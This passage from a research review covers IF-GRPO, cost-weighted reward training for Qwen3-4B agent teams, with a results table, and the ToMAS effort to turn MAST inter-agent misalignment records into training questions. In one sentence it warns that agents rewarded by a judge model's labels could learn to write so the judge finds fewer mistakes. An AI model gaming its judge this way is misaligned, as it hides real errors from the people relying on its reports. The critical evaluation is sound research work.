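Huang and colleagues then used these labels as a training signal. Their method, IF-GRPO, gives each mistake a cost that depends on its type and on what happened next. An invented fact that remains uncorrected costs 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82, while a harmless unnecessary action costs 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. C_i is the total cost of successful attempt i, and the method adjusts its advantage according to how this compares with the highest and lowest costs among the successful attempts in its group:

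$$A_i = A_i^{GRPO}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_{max} - C_i}{c_{max} - c_{min}}\right)$$

If two attempts succeed, each with an ordinary advantage of +1, the one with the lower cost gets +1.5 instead and the other gets +0.5. Failed attempts keep their usual advantage, so a failed attempt never gets a higher advantage than a successful one, however low its cost.

The experiments trained teams of Qwen3-4B agents with three different designs. The table shows how IF-GRPO's results differ from those of ordinary GRPO:

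| Team and benchmark | Accuracy (points) | Cost of mistakes per task | Mistakes per task | Mistakes per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, MMLU-Pro | +2.08 | +6.3% | +23.8% | −36.5% |
| AG2, GSMPlus | +0.46 | −30.8% | −39.7% | −42.4% |
| AG2, OlympiadBench | +2.31 | −1.0% | −21.9% | −46.2% |
| Teamwork, MMLU-Pro | +3.74 | +1.3% | +19.4% | −54.3% |
| Teamwork, GSMPlus | −4.88 | +2.3% | +9.0% | −22.8% |
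| Self-MoA, MMLU-Pro | +1.00 | +3.7% | +7.1% | +3.1% |
| Self-MoA, GSMPlus | +0.75 | −0.6% | −1.0% | −4.2% |

Accuracy rose in six of the seven configurations, but the cost of mistakes per task fell in only three, and by no more than 1% in two of those. In three configurations, accuracy rose while the number of mistakes per task increased.

On GSMPlus, the Teamwork team's accuracy fell by 4.88 points and its mistakes per task rose by 9%. Its mistakes per 1,000 tokens still fell by almost a quarter, because the team wrote about 40% more text. A developer who monitored only the rate per 1,000 tokens would have chosen the less accurate team.

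The results also changed when Huang and colleagues adjusted the cost weights by at most 10% and trained again. For AG2 on GSMPlus, IF-GRPO went from 0.30 mistakes per task to 0.60, which is worse than the 0.49 for ordinary GRPO, while accuracy rose from 72.21% to 73.29%. Either the method is very sensitive to its weights or repeated training runs vary a lot, and the study has too few runs to tell which. The labels used for the reward also came from a judge model, so the agents could learn to write in ways that made the judge find fewer mistakes.

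### Turning MAST cases into training items

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn MAST's records of inter-agent misalignment into training questions. Each record had to show one agent acting without taking proper account of what another knew, believed or intended, and make clear what that agent should have done instead. In one case, a supervisor offered account passwords to a Spotify agent that needed an access token. The training question asks what the agent needs and what the supervisor should provide.

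Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 records in full, and only 39 produced a usable question. Two people who independently classified a pilot sample of 18 records agreed on 17, a kappa of 0.92, so unclear criteria probably don't explain the low number. Ishfaq and Melo had also excluded 258 mathematics records because the labels on those records reflected problems with a partner that only ran code. That exclusion is further evidence that the label "inter-agent misalignment" covers many failures that have little to do with understanding another agent.

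Ishfaq and Melo then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on the 39 questions. The learning rate was so low that the weights hardly changed, and the trained model gave exactly the same answers as the original on 28 new questions. They therefore do not claim that training reduced failures. They add that the scoring was too weak for a firm conclusion, since it measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer.

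The reward varied widely even though the model barely changed. In one run, the logged average was 0.42 at step 50, 0.83 at step 150 and 0.13 at step 200. If the researchers had stopped at step 150, they could easily have concluded that the training was working.
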